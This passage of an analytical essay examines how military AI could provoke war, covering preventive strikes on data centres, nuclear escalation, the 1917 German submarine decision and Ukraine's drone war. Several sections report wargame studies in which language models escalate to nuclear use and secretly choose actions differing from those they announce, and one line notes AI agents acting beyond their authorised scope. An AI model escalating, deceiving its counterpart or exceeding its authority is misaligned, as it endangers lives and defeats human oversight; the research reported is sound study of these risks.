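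The hardest objection to answer is that there may be copies and computers in other places. The RAND researcher argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that a state might move its AI work into hardened underground sites, or train a model across many sites at once. But he argues that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that moving it would take years in which the rival could catch up. China could also plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or just claim to have done so, leaving the US military unsure whether to trust the model.

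These responses work best while the model is still in training. Once it is finished, its developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere, which would survive the bombing of one data centre. The attack could still slow the holder down by destroying chips it needs to run the model. But an opponent that relies on sabotage to prevent a model from being completed has to act before training ends, which encourages it to act early and on poor information.

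Evidence from Ukraine suggests that computing sites are wartime targets and that storing copies elsewhere makes them less useful to attack. In June 2022 Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise-missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. About a week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let the government store its data with commercial cloud companies, and officials moved much of it to data centres elsewhere in Europe. The government kept working. Russia would have had to attack countries outside the war, including NATO members, to destroy the copies with missiles, and it did not. A state that keeps copies of its military AI in an allied country may protect them in the same way, but if the opponent attacks them anyway, the war will spread.

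Fear of retaliation is the most general reason to doubt that a state would bomb a rival's data centres. Delaney notes that such an attack is far outside what governments now consider normal, while they are used to cyberattacks. He adds that it would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting, for example over Taiwan.

### Attacking before the capability is ready

Two Israeli attacks illustrate the difference between pre-emption, which is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent, and preventive attack. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing near the border. Israel claimed to have pre-empted an attack, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to launch one. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq did not yet have a bomb and no attack seemed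 imminent.

A state can reduce the danger of pre-emption by keeping its bombers on the ground where its opponent can see them. This does not reduce the danger of a preventive attack, because the opponent is worried about what the bombers will be able to do next year.

The earlier bargaining numbers can also show when the opponent would go to war before the software is ready. If the odds are even and war lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.1 in every round, fighting now is worth 0.40 to the opponent. The table assumes that the future holder concedes the whole territory in the current round to avoid war, and that the opponent gets the best terms the holder would accept in any later settlement.

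| What the opponent expects if it waits | Most that waiting can be worth | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives the holder a lasting 0.8 chance of winning | 0.37 | Attacks |
| The software gives the holder a lasting 0.7 chance of winning | 0.46 | Waits |
| The opponent copies the software after one round, and the holder bargains in the meantime | 0.61 | Waits |
| The opponent would copy the software after one round, so the holder attacks first | 0.19 | Attacks |

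A lasting lead gives the side that has it little reason to fight, but its opponent can expect to make concessions for years and may prefer to fight while it still has an even chance of winning.

With these numbers, the side that gets the software first would attack during the one round in which it leads, before the opponent could copy the software and catch up. If the opponent understands this, it attacks first, before the software exists. The ability to copy software quickly can therefore cause a war, even though a short lead should reassure the opponent, which has to survive only one bad round.

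The opponent can't be sure that the project will work. When a lasting lead is at stake and the opponent expects the best settlement the holder would later accept, it attacks only if it thinks the project has more than an 89 percent chance of succeeding. If it expects only the worst terms it would itself accept, a 22 percent chance is enough. The opponent's beliefs about how the holder would treat it can therefore matter as much as its intelligence about the software.

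Zachary Burdette, one of the RAND researchers who described six ways AI might lead to war, has studied preventive attack in more detail with Hiwot Demelash. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the paper identifies four variables that affect the risk of such an attack: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive measures would work, how much the state would lose by using them, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as a series of excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

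They find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. This fits the table, in which the opponent attacks over a large, lasting lead but not over a smaller one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the risk depends largely on whether national leaders believe AGI will be that powerful. If so, trying to convince them could make an attack more likely.

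Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A state that already has AGI would probably be the stronger side and would know from experience what the technology can do, whereas a state that fears a rival's future AGI would have to decide whether to attack based on a forecast.

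This judgement, like the similar one about the six routes to war, is less reassuring once a war has begun, because leaders no longer have to wonder whether conflict is inevitable.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar decision before, when a rival was trying to build a nuclear bomb. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They tested which conditions made such cases more likely.

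Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three factors were associated with a higher likelihood of attack on a nuclear program: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and very different foreign-policy interests. The estimated effect of past conflict was almost three times its margin of statistical uncertainty, and other researchers got the same figure when they reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks.

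The individual cases give a different impression of retaliation. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's in 1994. The United States held back both times, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India approved plans in the 1980s to attack a Pakistani enrichment plant but called off the raid at the last minute, partly because its officials feared international condemnation.

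The difference may arise because Fuhrmann and Kreps also counted strikes that governments seriously considered and then dropped, so Kennedy's deliberations count the same as a bombing raid. Fear of retaliation may stop many leaders from ordering an attack even if it does little to stop them from considering one.

States seem much more likely to attack nuclear facilities during a war. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), an article on a political science website, identifies only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Most of the others took place during wars. Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that served Germany's nuclear programme. Iran attacked Osiraq in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished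 power plant at Bushehr several times.

The record also fits Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly. Israel probably already had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East when it attacked Iraq and Syria. Egypt planned an attack on Israel's main nuclear facility during the 1967 crisis but did not carry it out. The Allied raids in Norway are an exception, since they were meant to prevent Germany from getting the bomb first. But by then both sides were already fighting a total war.

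In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than newspapers implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct attacks for the first time in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. This sequence supports their finding that past conflict makes such attacks more likely. They also expected restraint because Iran had spread its facilities across many sites and might have hidden some, but this did not prevent the attack.

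Dispersal and secrecy limit what an attack achieves. Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian reactors because each country relied on a single main site. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities for weeks but missed some because it did not know they existed. An attack can still help indirectly, as when France refused to keep supplying Iraq's programme after Israel's 1981 raid. An AI developer that depends on foreign chips might be vulnerable to a similar loss of supply.

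The comparison with AI is weakest on the point that matters most to the weaker side, which is whether the target has nuclear weapons. The states in the nuclear data were attacking countries without them, but the leading AI powers already have them. Fuhrmann found that several states considered striking a nuclear-armed rival, as the Soviet Union did with China's nuclear facilities in 1969. The only one he describes as trying is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991 and missed. Iraq was already losing a war against a coalition that included three nuclear powers.

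Beliefs about a lasting lead also affected players' choices in RAND's crisis games about AGI, in which a facilitator played the US national security adviser. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. Burdette and Demelash's argument would predict this, although players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

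### Nuclear threats and inadvertent escalation

If the opponent has nuclear weapons, it can threaten to use them unless the holder stops. The holder may not believe the threat, because carrying it out could lead to the opponent's own destruction. But the threat becomes easier to believe as the opponent runs out of other options, especially if the holder's attacks seem to endanger the opponent's nuclear weapons.

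Talmadge has studied whether a conventional war with the United States could lead China to use nuclear weapons. In such a war the United States would probably attack Chinese submarines, missile bases, air defences and command networks. Some of these also serve China's nuclear forces, so American commanders could destroy part of China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons while trying only to win the conventional war.

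Chinese leaders would have to interpret these losses during the fighting, with damaged communications and little trust in American assurances. Talmadge argues that they could reasonably suspect the United States of trying to disarm them with conventional weapons, or of preparing a nuclear attack. The United States could then provoke nuclear escalation without intending to, because Chinese leaders might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, even though China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

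China had fewer than 300 nuclear warheads in 2017, when the article appeared, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 in 2024. A larger force should make Chinese leaders less afraid of losing all of it. AI that finds mobile launchers could increase that fear, even if it found only some of them, because China would not know how many the United States could locate.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about who is ahead. One may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. They think even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis. The holder of the air-defence software might try to calm these fears by not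 interfering with any radar that also warns of nuclear attack, but the opponent would notice this restraint only if it could still trust its screens.

An off-the-record workshop held in Washington by the Atlantic Council think tank and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist suggests that the use of AI does not by itself make a nuclear response more likely. Participants considered an attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomatic action and electronic warfare were the most popular, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

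Participants also considered exploding a nuclear weapon to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics. They thought the explosion would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO, even if it happened over NATO's own territory. According to the Atlantic Council, their choices depended on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, not on whether the weapons used AI.

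This is consistent with the view of Mazarr and colleagues that escalation depends mainly on effects. It gives less support to Lin-Greenberg's ranking of weapons by visibility, since the participants preferred kinetic strikes to cyber operations. But NATO was in a strong position in the scenario, with other ways to stop the drones and no threat to its nuclear forces. The participants' reluctance to use a nuclear weapon is therefore weak evidence of how a state would act if it had lost its air defences and thought its nuclear forces were next. The Atlantic Council also describes a less likely but more dangerous future in which an adversary comes to regard a nuclear pulse as a legitimate response to military AI.

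### Demonstrating restraint

The stronger side can make the weaker side less desperate by convincing it that it will not be destroyed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the bargaining example, this would mean persuading the opponent that it will get better terms after the software is ready than it would otherwise expect. An opponent that would have attacked when the project had a 22 percent chance of success might then accept a much higher chance.

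A promise alone is unlikely to be enough. A government can make its promise more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it, for example by making the promise in public. But Patell and Guest describe two problems with this. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far more powerful. New leaders can also take power, or the current ones can want more once they have the chance to get it, so even an honest promise may not last.

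A stronger method is to make the harmful act difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Delaney mentions the idea of giving an AI system basic rules that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a system without that ban. The difficulty is proving that no copy exists without the ban.

Patell and Guest accept that no available measure would fully reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain complete dominance and use it ruthlessly. They expect real adversaries to be less certain, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. They also suggest that a temporary American lead would make reassurance easier, because the United States would have to keep its promise only until others caught up. This seems too optimistic if the United States knows its lead is temporary,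 since that is when it would have the most reason to attack. An adversary may find a short promise covering that period harder to believe than a long one.

### Riding out a rival's advantage

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose making the danger from AGI easier to survive. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy is meant to work whichever country develops AGI first, and it does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

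This has an advantage over restraint because a state can protect itself without trusting its rival. In the bargaining example, the opponent attacks if it expects the software to raise the holder's chance of winning to 0.8, but not if it expects only 0.7. Spare radars, decoys and crews trained to fight without a network might be enough to lower that chance from 0.8 to 0.7. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking a few of them.

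Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side can disable the other's AI projects. If one country hardens its data centres, rivals lose a way of stopping it short of war. Which approach is safer depends on how large an advantage AI could bring. Hardening removes the target and much of the reason to attack if the weaker side can survive a rival's lead. But if the lead would leave it at the rival's mercy, hardening may only give it a deadline to act. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it began operating, and a state that sees its rival moving computers underground may also decide to attack before the work is finished.

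## How leaders and AI advisers misjudge an advantage

A government with a decisive capability has to forecast what the capability will do and how other countries will respond. Germany's leaders made such a forecast in the winter of 1916–17, when they decided to let their submarines sink merchant ships without warning. They estimated almost exactly how much shipping the submarines would sink, but the decision still contributed to Germany's defeat in the First World War.

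### The submarine calculation

During 1916 Germany restricted its submarine attacks, mainly to keep the United States out of the war. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, wanted to lift the restrictions. In a memorandum to the head of the army on 22 December, he declared that an unrestricted campaign would force Britain to ask for peace within five months (Holtzendorff, 1916).

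Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied. Britain had about 20 million tons of merchant shipping, but he left out the large share that served the armed forces or Britain's allies and added the foreign ships that traded with Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and to frighten off another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. The total, 4.2 million tons, was 39 percent of the shipping that supplied Britain, and he did not believe the country could bear such a loss.

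Holtzendorff saw this as a temporary advantage. Bad harvests in North America would soon force Britain to fetch wheat from as far away as Australia. This would tie up more ships, but only until the next summer's crops came in. He warned that Germany might not get another chance to win. He also wanted to start by 1 February without notice, so that Britain and the neutral countries would have no time to prepare.

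He accepted that the campaign might bring the United States into the war, but he expected Britain to give up before many American troops could cross the Atlantic. Many German leaders therefore considered American entry irrelevant, according to the John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader 2026* (2026), a collection of documents on the decision. The Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January 1917.

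The submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month in the first four months of the campaign and 506,000 in the next two, according to Herwig in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. The average for the four months before the campaign was about 326,000 tons, based on monthly figures from WWI Today. An earlier German estimate, explained in Admiral Scheer's memoirs on the War Times Journal website, was 631,640 tons a month, within 0.3 percent of the average for the first four months.

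Britain's naval chief, Admiral Jellicoe, told a visiting American admiral in April 1917 that Germany would win unless the shipping losses stopped, and that he could see no way to stop them. But Britain did not ask for peace, and the United States had already declared war on Germany on 6 April.

### Which assumptions failed

Herwig compares the naval staff's assumptions with what happened.

| What the naval staff assumed | What happened |
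|---|---|
| Britain could not ration food or replace wheat | Britain introduced mild rationing, ploughed up grassland and mixed other flours into its bread, which saved about 13 weeks' worth of wheat flour |
| North America would have little wheat to spare | The 1916 harvest had been unusually poor, and American grain exports in 1917–18 were well above their pre-war level |
| Britain had a fixed pool of ships to draw on | Britain took over neutral and German ships and gave grain priority; four ships could carry a day's supply |
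| Convoys would only give submarines more targets | The Allies lost 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy |
| German crews would wreck their own ships in American ports | The United States seized the ships, and 18 of them carried almost half the troops its navy escorted to France |
| American troops would arrive too late to matter | Only 225,000 had landed by the end of 1917, but by the summer of 1918 they were arriving at about 10,000 a day |

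A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together under naval escort. A convoy is not much easier to find in a large ocean than a single ship, so many submarines found nothing to attack. Those that did find a convoy had to deal with its escorts. Britain adopted convoys widely only in the summer of 1917, after several months of heavy losses. Holtzendorff had considered convoys but dismissed them, partly because he expected them to be slow and to congest the ports.

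Most of these errors arose because the naval staff calculated the submarines' effect on the assumption that Britain would continue to eat, farm and ship goods as before. Herwig quotes the economic historian Avner Offer, who called a modern economy "a self-repairing mechanism, not a machine".

Herwig also blames the small size of the submarine force. A 1914 study estimated that a campaign around Britain would need at least 222 boats, but Germany began with 111 and could keep only about 32 on patrol. Yet Germany's boats sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had promised, so the shortage does not explain why the forecast failed.

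Germans had argued about unrestricted submarine warfare for almost two years, so haste doesn't explain the mistake either. Holtzendorff's staff had consulted bankers, grain merchants, industrialists and professors, and critics in the government had challenged the figures. But Herwig finds that even the critics argued on the navy's terms, about tonnage and food supplies. The navy's most precise numbers concerned what its own submarines could do, and that precision may have made the guesses about Britain and America seem more reliable than they were.

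The deadline was also misleading. Revolution overthrew the Russian monarchy in March 1917, about six weeks after the campaign began, and Russia soon stopped being a serious opponent. If Germany had waited until the spring, it might have had one fewer enemy without bringing the United States into the war.

### An advantage that nobody can count

German planners could at least count ships. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that a state can estimate the size of a rival's data centres but has much more trouble judging what the AI models inside them can do. Researchers disagree about how well standard tests measure a model's ability, and nobody knows how test scores translate into performance in battle.

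The holder of the air-defence software can test it on recorded radar signals, but those recordings come from crews who did not know about it. Once the war starts, the crews may switch their radars on less often, move them every night or set up decoys, just as German air defences adapted to Window. Recordings from earlier wars may be even less useful. The commentary warns that data from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan is a poor guide to present-day wars. It also predicts that opposing military AI systems will first meet in a real war, because neither side will want to reveal its best systems before then.

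The bargaining example shows that a small error can lead to a mistaken war. A holder about to lose its lead preferred to fight with a 0.8 chance of winning, but would do better to bargain if its real chance were below 0.74. Few governments could claim to know their chance of winning a war to within six percentage points.

Such errors can cause wars even if estimates are right on average. Suppose the holder's real chance of winning is 0.7, its analysts are equally likely to estimate 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and it attacks only if they estimate 0.8. It then attacks only when they have overestimated its chances. States that attack because of a new capability are therefore more likely than others to have overestimated it. Secrecy makes this worse because few people know enough to check the estimate, and they may include the people who built the software.

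Leaders can also misjudge how much a lead is worth. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, but its fleet remained a threat to Britain throughout the First World War. China has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as the United States but can still deter it. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that many policymakers treat second place in AI as total defeat. It suggests that a leader who thought his military AI was 85 percent better than the enemy's might feel invincible, although nobody has defined what "85 percent better" would mean.

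Johnson (2021) argues in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that a new military technology affects escalation only to the extent that it changes what leaders expect to happen in battle. He also describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which a state that relies heavily on a new resource gives its opponent a reason to attack that resource first. The holder of the air-defence software might think of its data centre mainly as a source of strength when the opponent sees it as the most valuable target.

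*False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), an article on the war in Ukraine, argues that new technologies made Russian leaders overconfident before their full-scale invasion in 2022. These technologies largely failed to bring Russia victories on the battlefield, and the article argues that Russia then came to rely more on nuclear weapons and nuclear threats.

Technology probably explains only part of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russian columns advanced on Kyiv as if they expected little resistance, so their leaders seem to have misjudged Ukrainian politics at least as badly as their own weapons. But any supposedly decisive capability can also lead to escalation if it disappoints its holder, who by then is in a war it cannot easily leave and may look for something stronger.

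### Drones and cheap force

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the crew made the difference by having people with military experience play two versions of the same crisis.

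Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Lin-Greenberg ran seven games with 28 players in teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a small plane whose four crew members had died.

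None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams suggested responses such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force, and some members joked about the loss.

Lin-Greenberg cautions that there were too few games to draw statistical conclusions, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three teams with crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

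The games could not show whether the players were responding to the deaths or to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, who chose a response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

But *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation (2019), finds that drones lead states to start military operations more often, although each operation is less likely to escalate. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they did not expect retaliation.

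These experiments measure how people respond to losing a machine, not to losing their air defences. A leader who has seen several drone incidents end without escalation may therefore underestimate the response to a much larger attack, even if that attack also puts none of his pilots at risk.

### Secret capabilities and AI advice

Schneider and two colleagues ran a larger game that is closer to the air-defence example. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports how its 580 players handled a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a secret way to attack the rival's nuclear command network, some learned that their own network was vulnerable, and for others both or neither was true.

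The researchers found that fear about a vulnerable network put no immediate pressure on players to use nuclear weapons before they lost them. The greater danger came from overconfidence in a secret capability, which encouraged teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate nuclear launch or let junior commanders order it. A game cannot show how often real leaders would behave this way, but the results support the idea that a secret advantage can be dangerous even when the opponent does not panic.

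AI could influence these decisions through the advice leaders receive. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect governments to use AI soon when deciding whether to go to war, either as an adviser or in automatic defences. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Models that write fluently may strengthen this bias because they seem to have weighed the arguments as a person would.

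In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but many ministers and generals probably also know only a little about AI.

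In December 2024 George Mason University's National Security Institute compared human and AI advisers in a game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. According to its report, *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI team made long lists of recommendations that covered almost everything a policymaker might consider, including evacuation plans and public messaging. The human team concentrated on what it considered most urgent and made a few large decisions. One game is not enough to tell which approach gives better results. But a longer list may not help a president who has ten minutes to decide, and who could easily mistake thoroughness for good judgement.

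The National Security Institute later had AI play the adversary in a game for defence attachés from NATO countries. Its paper *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the AI could make a state's behaviour look too rational, leaving out its leader's psychology, the regime's interests and political instability. An officer who practises against such an opponent may expect a real enemy to give up as soon as the numbers show that it should, much as Holtzendorff expected of Britain.

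Advice can determine a decision even when the leader keeps formal authority over it. In 1917 the Kaiser had the final say over submarine warfare, and he approved a campaign that his naval staff's tables had made look certain to succeed. AI advice could have the same effect, even if the AI Frontiers commentary is right to doubt that leaders will let AI make their most important decisions. The commentary notes that politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and that American law requires human involvement in nuclear decisions. Those are good reasons to expect leaders to keep the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

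### Language models in command

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight fictional countries. All five showed signs of escalation that was hard to predict. The models were not very capable and are now long out of date.

The same year, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the details of the scenario. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers told them to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious weakness in an adviser that has to predict how a particular leader will respond.

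*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested three newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

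In every game, at least one side made a nuclear signal, such as raising its alert level. Both sides did so in 95 percent of games. The table shows how often each model went further, as a share of the 14 times it led a country.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
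| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic strike above using tactical weapons, so a model that only made the threat could count as having used them.

Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. In 2026, AI agents also acted beyond their authorised scope outside simulations, which adds another way for a conflict to escalate by accident.

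None of the models ever chose even a minor concession. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent with a deadline. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A state with a decisive capability could make the same mistake by assuming that an opponent that had held back would also accept defeat.

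### Why the games are not a forecast

In 95 percent of the games Payne ran with AI models, both sides made nuclear signals, as real governments have done in crises without firing a nuclear weapon. The AI Frontiers commentary, like many news reports, instead describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time.

Payne's scenarios also encouraged some of the reasoning he found in the models. In the games about rising and declining powers, the models always argued that they had to act before the opportunity passed, and Payne treats this as support for theories of preventive war. But at least one of these scenarios included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of other details in the scenarios that had one.

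Nobody played the same games with human teams, so the results don't show whether people would have been more restrained than the models. Human players might also take more risks in a game than in a real crisis. The results are better evidence of how sharply a model's behaviour can change with the situation than of how far a government using AI advice would escalate.

A more recent game had a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a militarised border dispute between two nuclear powers. Having read Rivera and Payne, they expected the crisis to escalate. There were nuclear demonstrations, but the players avoided war for several turns. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that researchers don't yet know whether escalation by AI players comes from the model, its instructions,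 the rules of the game or some combination of these.

Officials can already check how much a model's recommendation depends on how they ask for it. They could give the model the same crisis with and without a deadline, or describe their country first as the stronger side and then as the weaker one. A real deadline may justify different advice, because a harvest or a rival's progress can close an opportunity. But if the model recommends an attack only when told that this is the last chance, officials should check whether that is true.

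## What AI-assisted wars since 2022 show

Researchers cannot repeat a real war without AI to see what difference it made, as they can with a wargame. Armed forces have used AI on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022, in Gaza since 2023, and in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The questions for each war are what the AI did, how large an advantage it gave, whether the side that had it widened its targets or aims, and, if so, whether AI was the reason.

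Nobody can answer the last question with much confidence. Governments keep their targeting software secret, and most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials or from commanders with reason to praise their own equipment. Three wars are also a small sample. In two of them, the side with the better AI would have been much stronger anyway, because Israel and the United States had modern air forces and neither Hamas nor Iran could stop them from bombing. Ukraine and Russia were more evenly matched, so a technical lead was more likely to make a visible difference.

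### Ukraine: short leads in a long war

Much of the AI used in Ukraine sorts information. Yuriy Myronenko, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helped map the targets it found, according to Arab News.

AI also steers some drones at the end of their flight. A pilot normally controls a small attack drone by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 Noema essay by the American defence analyst John Arquilla, describes how one Ukrainian operator may guide several drones to an area and pick their targets, then leave the attack to software. The software can also take over if jamming cuts the radio link.

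A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of its targets because they are camouflaged. Arquilla credits AI drones with helping to slow the Russian army to a smaller daily advance than the British managed on the Somme. But mines, artillery and drones with human pilots also slowed it, and he does not separate their effects from those of AI drones.

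Ukraine gained its clearest lead at sea. On 29 October 2022 it used small uncrewed boats full of explosives to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, the main naval base in occupied Crimea. Russia apparently used a similar boat against a bridge near Odesa on 10 February 2023, but it did not hit a Ukrainian naval vessel with one until August 2025. Russia's boats had few targets because Ukraine had almost no large warships left. In the meantime, naval drones and Western missiles drove much of the Russian fleet from Sevastopol to ports further east, and Ukraine reopened its own ports to merchant ships without Russian consent. Ukraine's lead owed little to AI, because human operators steered the boats by satellite link.

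Russia was ahead of Ukraine with drones that receive the pilot's commands through a thin fibre-optic cable trailing behind them, so radio jamming has no effect. Ukrainian troops found one in March 2024, and from that summer Russia used them in growing numbers against roads supplying Ukrainian soldiers in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine was testing its own models by December and flying them in combat early in 2025. Russia's lead of somewhat less than a year helped it push Ukrainian troops out of most of Kursk in March 2025, although it also had more soldiers there, including thousands from North Korea.

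Neither Ukraine nor Russia had a clear lead in software that guides a drone to its target. In autumn 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had begun to attack without a human operator. Russian manufacturers made similar claims at about the same time for the Lancet, a loitering munition. Both sides could buy the same commercial cameras and chips and adapt published image-recognition software, so neither needed to steal much from the other.

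None of these leads seems to have changed what either government was fighting for. Russia proclaimed the annexation of four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, when its army was retreating. Ukraine committed itself more firmly to recovering all its territory that year, after using infantry, armour and Western artillery to win battles. A few months' lead in one kind of drone probably changed the odds of winning the war too little to justify taking a new risk.

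Drones widened the range of targets. Ukraine used long-range models to hit refineries and airfields deep inside Russia, which it had few other means of reaching. But its leaders had already been asking Western governments for missiles that could do this. Talmadge found that Cold War leaders, too, first wanted to be able to escalate and then looked for a weapon.

### Russia's nuclear threats

On the first day of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and he made further threats as the war went on. President Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone because he did not want to fight Russia directly. He also waited until November 2024 to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia. Russia responded by loosening its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and firing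 a new type of ballistic missile at Dnipro, without a nuclear warhead.

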